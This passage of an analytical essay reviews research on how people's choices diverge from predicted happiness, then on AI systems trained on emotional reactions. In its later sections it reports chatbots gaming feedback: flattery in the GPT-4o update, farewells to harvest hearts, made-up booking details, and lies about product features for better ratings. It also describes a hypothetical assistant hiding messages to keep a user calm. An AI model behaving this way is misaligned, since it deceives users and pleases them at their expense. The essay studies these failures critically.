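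The wording of the happiness question mattered too. In Denver, people's predictions of which option would make them more *satisfied with life* explained 65% of the variation in choice, against 55% for predictions of which would make them *feel happier during a typical week*. This makes sense if people count money and purpose when they judge their lives as a whole. But some of the students predicted how happy they would be in the few minutes after choosing, and their predictions explained about as much of the variation as other students' predictions about their lives as a whole (37% and 39%). Predictions about those few minutes were the closest the survey came to measuring momentary reactions, but they are weak evidence that such reactions reflect what people value, because people probably expect to be pleased at having just picked what they wanted, whether or not they will enjoy living with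 it.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee thinks mismatches like these are mistakes. He thinks that when people choose, they give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. Only 7% of the Cornell students called any of their mismatches a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one. Many explained that they had put their family's happiness, or a long-term goal, ahead of their own happiness. Hsee could still be right, because someone dazzled by a salary might well describe it as a long-term goal.

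That explanation works less well for another question the researchers tried out, which asked people to compare a world where women had gained more political and economic freedom with one where they had not. Significantly more people chose the freedoms while expecting to be happier without them than rejected the freedoms while expecting to be happier with them. The choice doesn't involve anything like a salary, and it is hard to see why caring about freedom for its own sake should be a miscalculation.

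### Medical graduates

The job choices in these surveys were hypothetical, so the same four economists studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred From Happiness Data?* (2014). A marginal rate of substitution is how much of one thing a person would give up to get more of another. American medical students rank the hospital programs where they would like to train, and a national matching system uses the rankings to assign students to programs. Shortly after 561 students had submitted their rankings, the researchers asked them how happy and how satisfied they expected to be in each program, and what they expected the program to be like, including its prestige.

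The students' rankings implied substantially different trade-offs from their expected well-being. Answers about life satisfaction again came closer to the real rankings than answers about happy feelings, even when the researchers added up the feelings students expected over time. In a blog post introducing the paper, Kimball (2015), one of the four researchers, described it as showing that happiness and utility are distinct. The students had strong reasons to rank carefully, so the gap between happiness and choice can't come only from people answering hypothetical questions carelessly.

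### What a point of happiness is worth

A choice between two jobs changes many aspects of life at once. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate these aspects. They asked Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 126 aspects of their lives over the past year from 0 to 100. The aspects ranged from "How happy you feel" to "You getting enough sleep". People then chose between small changes to two aspects at a time.

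The survey might ask a woman who rated her own happiness at 58 and her family's at 70 whether she would rather raise her own to 62 or her family's to 72. The instructions, which Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reproduce in a web appendix, told people to assume that everything else in their lives would stay the same. For public matters such as air pollution, the instructions told people to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two copies of Earth that differed only in that respect. This was meant to stop them from choosing for the sake of strangers.

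The economists assume that a person picks a change in aspect *j* over a change in aspect *k* when

Mⱼ × Δⱼ > Mₖ × Δₖ

where Δ is the size of the change in points and M is the aspect's marginal utility, the value of one more point of it. If the woman prefers 2 points for her family to 4 for herself, a point of her family's happiness must be worth more than twice as much to her as a point of her own. Only such ratios can be estimated, so the researchers set the average aspect at 1 and call the results relative marginal utilities. Their statistical model also allows for people who answer inconsistently or want different things.

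The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people. People valued a point of feeling happy, or of being satisfied with their lives, about 1.6 to 2 times as much as a point of the average aspect. They typically valued aspects to do with family, financial security and health 5 to 20 times as much as the average, and parents valued their children's health 67 times as much. According to conference slides by Benjamin and colleagues, the ten most valued aspects all concerned family or other loved ones, and not having lost the people who had mattered most to the respondent ranked fourth.

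This result differs from the 2012 surveys, in which happiness was by far the best guide to choice, probably because the options in the earlier question could differ in many ways at once. A job with more purpose, better colleagues and less worry about money will probably also make a person happier, so expected happiness partly summarizes the other advantages. The later question measures how much people value happiness when none of those advantages come with it. Happiness could therefore be a good sign that people are getting what they want, even if they mostly want other things.

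The estimates also measure the value of a small increase in each aspect, rather than the value of all of it. A person who is already cheerful may not care much about one more point of happiness but would still hate to lose all of it. For many aspects, people with lower ratings did value an extra point more.

The figure for children's health is particularly hard to interpret. Parents have to imagine their child becoming healthier while their own happiness stays the same. Many probably can't do this, in which case the 67 includes some of the relief they would feel. A point may also not mean the same thing for a child's health as for one's own happiness, although the ranking barely changed when the researchers measured each aspect in standard deviations instead. The 896 people had also answered at least nine rounds of these questions for small payments, and they may be unusual in other ways.

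Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked a simpler version of the question in *Would You Choose to Be Happy?* and got the same general answer. They found that people in Britain and the United States would trade off happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education.

### Answers that sound good

Few parents would tell a survey that they would rather have a higher income than healthier children. To see how much this kind of social pressure mattered, Benjamin and colleagues asked about each aspect of life whether someone would play down how much they want it because wanting it openly might make them look bad. Respondents thought this was most likely for having a higher income than those around them and least likely for their children's health.

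The answers accounted for 15% of the variation in the aspects' estimated values (on a logarithmic scale). The effect is large at the extremes, where the scores alone would predict that a point of children's health is worth about 15 times as much as a point of relative income. When the researchers removed this effect, the ranking of the aspects changed little (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.94). People also gave low values to feeling generous (107th out of 126) and doing their duty (103rd), which would be unlikely if they were mainly trying to look good.

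Correcting for this effect may remove too much. Parents really do care about their children, and society also approves of their doing so, but the correction attributes the whole overlap to people's wish to look good. In a later revision, Benjamin and colleagues therefore give a range, from estimates that take people's answers at face value to estimates that correct them, perhaps excessively. They conclude that people value family, money and health most, but they no longer rank the three. They also describe happiness, life satisfaction and meaning as "all important", whereas the first version suggested that theories of well-being overemphasize happiness and life satisfaction.

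Hypothetical choices can mislead even when people answer honestly. *What Do People Want?* cites an experiment in which people overstated what they would pay for a steak, but not how much extra they would pay for a better one. This is some reassurance about hypothetical trade-offs, but it may not apply to those people have less practice making, such as giving up peace of mind for their sister's health.

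Language models can now answer this kind of question too. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) presented pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life in each pair they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model that always gave the most popular answer would also pass this test. If 70% of people prefer the first life, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the popular answer matches a random person's choice 70% of the time. Passing the test therefore doesn't require knowing anything about the particular person, and *What Do People Want?* found that people's values differ far more within demographic groups than between them.

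### From expected feelings to actual ones

None of these surveys recorded a momentary reaction. The 2012 surveys and the study of medical students asked how happy people expected to be, and *What Do People Want?* asked about happiness over a whole year. In Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's terms, the surveys mostly compare predicted utility with something like decision utility, and leave out experienced utility. So the 83% agreement doesn't mean that momentary reactions would match people's choices 83% of the time.

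The true figure is probably lower. Suppose, for illustration, that people correctly predict which of two options will feel better 75% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated to whether they choose the option they expect to feel better. Their choice would then match their later feelings when they choose the option they expect to feel better and predict correctly, or when they do neither, which is 0.83 × 0.75 + 0.17 × 0.25, or about 66% of the time.

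But the surveys do show something that recordings of feelings could not, which is that people sometimes choose an option they expect to make them less happy. A student might expect to be happier as a musician and still choose law. A perfect record of the student's future feelings, shown in advance, might only confirm that expectation, so better measurement of feelings won't close this part of the gap between happiness and choice. Nor will it show how much people value things they rarely think about, such as their savings or a child's healthy lungs.

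### Errors in predicting feelings

The other part of the gap depends on how well people predict their feelings. Sunstein (2026), in *Miswanting*, accepts that what people are willing to pay for a thing is generally a reasonable measure of how much it will benefit them. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, the best-known critics of that assumption, argue that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them, an error they call the impact bias.

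In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference for years. But among former assistant professors from the same university, those who had been refused tenure were not significantly less happy than those who had received it. The researchers argue that people don't foresee how well they will find consolations and reasons to think that things turned out for the best. People also focus on the event and forget that the rest of life will continue.

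In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that much of this error comes from the questions researchers ask. People asked how happy they will be in general if their candidate loses an election may take the question to mean how they will feel *about the loss*. After the election, researchers ask them how happy they are in general, when they may be thinking about something else. When Levine and colleagues made the two questions match, people's predictions were considerably more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. The size of the error is therefore in dispute, and it probably varies with how the question is worded.

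Even a large error may not lead to a bad choice. If people overestimate the effect of every option by half, they will still rank the options correctly. But they may rank them wrongly if they get used to one thing faster than another. Suppose a woman chooses the higher salary over the extra sleep because she expects the salary to raise her happiness by 10 points and the sleep to raise it by 6 (again, invented numbers). If she gets used to the money until it adds only 2 points, while the sleep would still add 5, she has picked the option that feels worse. Her reactions a year later would be better evidence of that mistake than any survey she filled in beforehand. They would still not settle whether she should go back, because she may have wanted the money for her children.

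### Wanting to feel bad

The psychologist Maya Tamir has found exceptions to the assumption, made so far, that people would rather feel good than bad, other things being equal. In *Hedonic and Instrumental Motives in Anger Regulation* (2008), Tamir, Mitchell and Gross told participants that they were about to play a computer game and asked what they would like to do first. People expecting a confrontational game were more inclined to listen to angry music and recall events that had made them angry than people expecting a peaceful one. Anger improved performance in the confrontational game but not in the peaceful one.

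These participants presumably wanted to win and used anger to help them do so. This differs from addiction, in which people can want something without liking it, because the participants could explain what the anger was for. An observer who recorded their anger would be right that it was unpleasant, but would not help them by calming them down.

Other unpleasant feelings seem right to the person who has them, whether or not they are useful. Nussbaum was afraid and angry on the flight to see her dying mother, but it's hard to believe she would have preferred to feel cheerful. Tamir and colleagues (2017), in *The Secret to Happiness: Feeling Good or Feeling Right?*, surveyed 2,324 students in eight countries about the emotions they felt and the emotions they wanted to feel. Students whose emotions were closer to the ones they wanted reported greater well-being, and this was also true for unpleasant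 emotions such as anger. This is only a correlation, and contented people may be less inclined to wish they felt differently. Still, it suggests that an observer needs to know both how bad a feeling is and whether the person objects to it.

### Kahneman changes his mind

Kahneman did much to revive the idea that felt experience is a measure of how well people's lives are going. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that he had come to think this measure was incomplete, because people's goals matter so much to what they do and how they feel about it. He no longer accepted a concept of well-being that ignores what people want, but he also rejected one that ignores how they feel as they live.

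By 2018 he had gone further, telling interviewers that he no longer thought people tried to maximize their happiness in the sense he had spent years measuring. He said they wanted to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which leads them to pursue quite different things, such as achieving goals and meeting expectations.

The 2012 surveys and the medical students' rankings fit this view, since life satisfaction predicted choices better than happiness did. *What Do People Want?* fits it less well. If people wanted only life satisfaction, they would place no value on anything else once their satisfaction was held fixed. Yet they valued a point of life satisfaction only about twice as much as a point of the average aspect, and far less than a point of a child's health. Some parents may have failed to hold their satisfaction fixed. But a mother who wants her son to recover usually wants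 the recovery itself, and would want it even if she never found out about it.

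## AI systems trained on emotional reactions

A system trained only to make a sick child's mother feel relieved could succeed by telling her that the child was better, whether or not he was. Developers have trained several AI systems on people's reactions, or on estimates of those reactions, and some of these systems learned to please people in ways that did the people little good.

### From a reaction to a reward

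Training on reactions usually takes four steps. The developer records a reaction, such as a frown or a tap on a heart icon, and turns it into a number, perhaps +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. The developer then trains a reward model to predict that number from the situation and the system's behavior, which makes it possible to score new behavior without recording more reactions. Finally, the developer adjusts the system so that it more often acts in ways that get high predicted scores.

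In a method called TAMER, for example, a person watches a program work and presses one key to approve (+1) and another to disapprove (−1). After each press, the reward model adjusts its prediction of the person's feedback. In simplified form, the adjustment follows the same kind of rule that described how people learned the racing cars' chances of winning. If the model predicted 0.2 for a jump, the person approves, and the learning rate is 0.1, the prediction rises by a tenth of the difference between 1 and 0.2, to 0.28. In the simplest version of TAMER, the program then always picks the action with the highest predicted feedback.

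The number TAMER receives from a key press doesn't show what caused the person's reaction. People also take a moment to respond, so TAMER has to spread the credit for each key press over the program's last few actions.

### Training with faces

Pressing keys to give feedback is tiring, and trainers tend to do it often at first and then rarely. Their facial expressions keep changing, so some researchers have tried to use those as feedback.

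*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) tested whether a user's facial expressions could help a program learn the user's preferences. The program controlled a simulated gripper, in a task based on prosthetic arms, and had to pick up each object with the grip the user preferred. The user pressed a button to penalize a wrong choice. One version learned only from the button. Another also used a webcam to track 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and learned which expressions tended to come before a penalty. When every object was new, the user pressed the button about 137 times over 15 grasps with the webcam version and 624 times with the button-only version. The button-only version did better when there were only two grips to choose from.

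The webcam version's only input was the points on the user's face, so it learned to try one grip after another until the user looked pleased. It never learned which grip suited which object. The experiment also had only one user, who was trained and whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, used TAMER to teach a program to play a version of Super Mario while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would help train the program, although only their key presses did. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing them with the relatives or friends training in the same room.

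The researchers kept the data from 498 visitors and trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether a person had pressed the key for approval or disapproval. Guessing would be right about half the time. The network's accuracy was:

| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked to use expressions | 66% | 73% |
| Asked to use expressions | 70% | 78% |

The network did best with people who were both competing on a leaderboard and making faces on purpose, so the expressions it read best were partly performed. But the leaderboard improved its results even when nobody had asked people to make faces, probably because they cared more about the game.

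Li and colleagues then replayed the training sessions with the network's guesses in place of the key presses. In three of the four conditions, the program learned only a little better than it did from random feedback. With the most readable faces, it reached a game score of about 10, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct. Real use would be harder, because the network only had to interpret faces at moments when someone had pressed a key. In ordinary life, it would also have to distinguish a smile about the game from a smile about something else, such as a remark from a family member.

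### A face is not a feeling

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion in many ways, and the same expression can accompany different emotions or none. Someone who scowls may just be concentrating. Researchers also know too little about how context and culture affect expressions.

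In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett estimated that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Suppose a man is angry 10% of the time, and also scowls 10% of the time when he isn't angry (both numbers are invented). The probability that he is angry when he scowls is then

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.22

The scowl is evidence of anger, but he is still probably not angry. If he isn't scowling, the probability that he is angry falls only from 10% to about 8%.

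*Professional actors demonstrate variability* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 kinds of emotion, and found that the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* found more encouraging results. Using 45,231 videos of people's reactions, it identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces can therefore carry a lot of information across thousands of videos, even if a single scowl is hard to interpret.

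Tests of FaceReader, a program that rates facial expressions, have had mixed results. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, FaceReader's ratings of how pleasant people felt correlated 0.46 with their own ratings in one group and 0.87 in another, but its ratings of how aroused they felt did not correlate significantly in either. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* found no correlation even for pleasantness. It compared different people, whereas two earlier studies with better results had compared the same people in different moods. FaceReader may be better at detecting that someone looks happier than usual than at telling which of two people is happier. That would suit an AI system that learns what people value, because it mostly needs to compare one person's reactions to different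 things.

Many systems learn from observers' labels, so at best they learn how people seem to feel. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model described the emotions of people working with a robot. On a measure of similarity in meaning, its descriptions scored 0.86 against observers' labels but 0.69 against what people said they had felt. People reported their feelings after the task, so imperfect memory could explain some of the gap. In the customer service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between observers' labels and participants' own was only about 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

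Models don't always match observers' labels either. *EmoS* (2026) tested Gemini 3 and Qwen 3 Omni Flash on a pilot set with seven emotion categories, and both scored below 70%. Stronger models have appeared since, but even a perfect score would only show that a model can identify the emotions observers perceive.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on observers' emotion labels. They used 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a model that used the audio scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of how excited speakers were, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. Models that used the transcript scored about 0.3 against speakers' ratings of how good or bad they felt. A general-purpose language model reached 0.8 on the monologues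 that seemed to matter most to the speaker personally, but agreement was close to zero on those that seemed to matter least.

This is encouraging for inferring values, because feelings seem easiest to read when the subject matters to the speaker. People may simply put their feelings into words more clearly when they talk about their own lives. The result needs confirmation, though, because the language model that scored 0.8 was also used to label which monologues were personally significant.

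### Hearts for a chatbot

Developers can let people click on an icon to show a reaction, instead of reading their faces. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the hearts that people gave to messages from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. Users give a heart by holding down a finger on a message and choosing the icon, and they do this for about one message in a thousand.

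The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages that got a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying, while the same rise for thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. Someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that the hearted messages made people stay.

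The training data consisted of a million messages, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. The researchers chose the messages so that 10% had received a heart. They labeled those messages 1 and the rest 0, but a 0 is weak evidence that anyone disliked the message. A correct answer about train times probably gets no heart, and a person who never uses hearts won't give one to any message.

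The reward model was very good at predicting hearts. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Those scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how much each version had changed the rate of hearts among real users.

Next, they trained three versions of a new chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. All three also used reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

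| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

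Han and colleagues found that the reward model gave high scores to warm, empathetic messages, many of them farewells. The model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

The farewells arose because people often give a heart to the last message of a conversation they have enjoyed. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The heart was presumably for the whole conversation, but the reward model learned to associate it with the goodbye. Both versions of the chatbot trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot answered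 that it had been nice chatting. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish.

Some of the rise in hearts per message may not reflect happier users. Suppose one conversation in a hundred gets a heart, and the average conversation shrinks from ten messages to eight. The rate then rises 25%, from one heart per 1,000 messages to one per 800, although people have given no more hearts than before. If the cheerful tone also pleased people, shorter conversations can't explain the whole rise, but a chatbot that ends conversations early would look better on this measure than it deserves.

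### Thumbs-up for flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favor more agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings were therefore part of the cause, but OpenAI doesn't say how large a part. In some cases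 the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy at that stage, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the other results. It released the update on the strength of those results and later called this "the wrong call".

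The trial with users was a poor check on the training because it relied on similar evidence. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If people enjoy being told that a bad business plan is brilliant, they will rate the flattery highly both in training and in the trial. The testers were a more independent source because they considered whether the model behaved well, not only whether they enjoyed it.

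OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Simulated feelings

Training on simulated users avoids experimenting on real ones, but it brings back the problem of reading emotions, because a model has to predict how a person would have felt.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a system that helps people with tasks such as finding a place that suits them and booking it. At each turn, the system drafted several replies, and a simulated user responded to each one with a message and an emotion. A positive emotion scored 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. The reward for a reply was

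(its score − the average score of the drafts) / the standard deviation of those scores

so the system learned to prefer whichever draft went down better than the alternatives. If four drafts scored 1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards would be about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

Training on this reward alone raised the simulated users' average sentiment from 0.342 to 0.404, but the share of dialogues in which the user got what they wanted fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. The system also left out or made up details more often. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the simulated user even when its information is incomplete or false. A real customer might be delighted to hear that a hotel room is booked and find out only at the front desk that it isn't.

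Rewarding sentiment does not always reduce success. When the researchers repeated the training with a different base model, rewarding sentiment alone raised success from 47.5% to 49.8%. With the original model, rewarding both sentiment and success did best: 58.0% of dialogues succeeded, and the sentiment score was 0.352. Paid participants who tried that version also rated their feelings afterwards a little higher than those who tried one trained without emotion (4.22 against 4.05 out of 5, with about a hundred ratings each).

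In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to give emotional support, with a simulated user's feelings as the only reward, apart from a format rule in some versions. A language model played a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each of the chatbot's replies, this language model updated the person's emotion score, which ranged from 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100. On a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user, training raised a small model's score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of the time. Its scores in mathematics and coding hardly changed.

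Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning about the character. That makes the score easier to inspect, but there is no person whose feelings could confirm it. They report that scores from this kind of simulation correlate with established psychological measures of relationships and empathy. However, by default the same language model simulated the users in both training and the benchmark, so some of the chatbot's improvement may come from learning which replies that model scores highly. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and demanding, the trained chatbot scored 59.6.

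During training, the chatbot began using much more praise and empathy but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it could also reflect which replies the simulator rates highly. Someone about to miss a rent payment may feel better after a kind message but still need to know whom to call.

Language models may not be able to stand in for people here. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) collected 33,679 of people's written descriptions of their own experiences, hid the emotion words and asked 14 models to fill them in. The models' guesses often didn't match what the writers said they felt.

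*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system designed to allow for differences between people. A language model infers the user's personality and preferences from the conversation, then writes and grades replies from that person's point of view. These grades help train a reward model for empathy. The researchers didn't want human annotators to do the grading because they expected annotators to favor replies they would like themselves. Because the model can also misjudge someone's preferences, the researchers had the person who originally labeled each conversation check the results.

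### Three different faults

Suppose the father's home assistant learns from his facial expressions and tries to keep him in a good mood while he looks after his three-year-old. The assistant could go wrong in three ways.

The assistant could misread his reaction, for example by recording anger when he scowls while concentrating on getting shampoo out of the child's hair. A better camera might help, as might more recordings of how he looks when he is angry.

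Even if the assistant detected emotions perfectly, it could still draw the wrong conclusion from his irritation about what he values, and offer to find a babysitter.

Or the assistant could learn to produce the reaction without giving him what he cares about. Suppose it learns that he stays calmer when it doesn't pass on messages from the nursery about his child biting people. His calm is genuine, and on most evenings it may be a fair sign that things are going well, but he would be furious if he found out that the assistant had kept those messages from him.

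Real cases can combine these faults. Meta's researchers could easily identify the reaction because they knew exactly which messages had received hearts. But a heart reflected warmth more than accuracy, and the chatbot also learned to say goodbye to get one. With GPT-4o, it is hard to tell how far users sincerely preferred flattery and how far training led the model to flatter them more than they had ever wanted.

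A system may learn to produce the reaction at the expense of what people value, and this is hard to spot in advance because it may not appear until training starts. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, but helpfulness fell as they put more weight on hearts in training. This was partly because helpfulness then counted for a smaller share of the training. Still, a developer who had checked only the correlation might have expected both to rise.

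Maximizing a score can turn random error into bias. Random errors cancel out in an average, but a system that picks the highest-scoring reply will tend to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose a chatbot drafts several equally good replies, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the chatbot picks the best of four drafts, the number Han and colleagues used, the winner's score will be about 1 point too high on average. With a hundred drafts, it will be about 2.5 points too high.

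Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. This should stop the chatbot from answering a greeting with a goodbye, while still letting it say goodbye to someone who is leaving. But a false answer's predicted hearts could still count if the helpfulness model didn't detect the error.

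## Immediate reactions and later judgements compared as training signals

If a chatbot's false answer pleases someone, developers can ask for their opinion again after they find out it was false. This is slow with real customers, who must first experience the consequences of the false answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model simulate what happens next, and the evaluator gave an opinion only after seeing the simulation.

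### Rating advice after the outcome

The method's full name is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main test, a chatbot advised simulated customers in an online shop. Each customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the chatbot could see the three products' features. After asking questions, the customer bought one product or none.

In the ordinary version of the training, an evaluator, which was a language model playing the customer, compared two such conversations and picked the better one straight after the customer's decision. In the hindsight version, a language model first simulated what followed, including whether the television had the right resolution, and the evaluator then made its choice.

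Liang and colleagues argue that on-the-spot ratings go wrong because they depend on the customer's predictions, which the chatbot can influence. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an 8K television is worth 1 to the customer, any other television is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. None of the three televisions is 8K. If the chatbot says that one of them is, and the customer is 90% convinced, buying it seems worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. An on-the-spot rating therefore rewards the lie, while a rating after the television arrives punishes it. Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the chatbot can't improve its score by misleading people as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

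The researchers gave each decision a "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. After one small model was trained on immediate ratings, its simulated customers' satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility averaged −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have made one. Training with simulated hindsight gave an average satisfaction of 0.41 and an average true utility of 0.18. When the chatbot's own underlying model simulated the hindsight, true utility was still 0.12.

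The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. People rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
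|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained chatbot. But among people who used that chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher true utility. There was no significant relationship among people who used the other chatbot. Satisfaction therefore seems to be reasonable evidence of a good purchase when the chatbot hasn't been trained to produce it.

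The shop is an easy case for later judgement because the researchers assigned each person a requirement, so they knew what counted as a good purchase. Nobody has a similar standard for judging whether a person should leave a job. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of multi-stage decisions. The study also used ratings of a service, which probably mix feeling with some thought, so they are only a rough stand-in for momentary emotional reactions.

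### Asking again two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose collecting later judgements from real users. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer soon after the conversation. It then searches their Gmail account for a related email and, when it finds one, prompts them to reconsider. Someone who asked for help planning a trip might get the second request when they open a booking confirmation.

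Eight people tried BITE for two weeks, which let the researchers test whether people will supply later judgements. The researchers did not train a model on the results, so they have not tested whether those judgements would produce a better chatbot.

Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. People changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of these, and lowered it in 32. This is weak evidence of a general decline in trust. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), the other four such comparisons were not significant, and a couple of disillusioned users could account for much of the decline.

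The participants' explanations are more informative. One, relying on the chatbot, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that it had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and decided that the chatbot's answer had been more accurate and relevant than it first seemed. In both cases the later judgement was better because the person had checked something, and the two-day delay alone would presumably have added little.

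### What made people angry on Twitter

The shoppers liked bad advice because the chatbot had misinformed them. But even when people can see everything they are reacting to, as with a tweet, their reactions can conflict with what they say they want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as whether the user would reply, retweet or linger for two minutes. The users then read both sets in a mixed order. They rated the emotions each tweet expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

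The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). For political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Readers wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less than the recent ones (by 0.18). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

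A platform that interpreted engagement as approval would therefore have given people more political anger than they said they wanted. The anger was probably still evidence of which issues mattered to them, but not evidence that they wanted to read about those issues.

Milli and colleagues also ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person had said they wanted. The top ten expressed less anger than the algorithm's ten and made people happier. They also included fewer partisan tweets, but mainly because the ranking removed tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side and left hostility towards the other side about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that mostly agrees with them. A larger pool of tweets might reduce this problem, since the twenty may have included few civil tweets from opponents.

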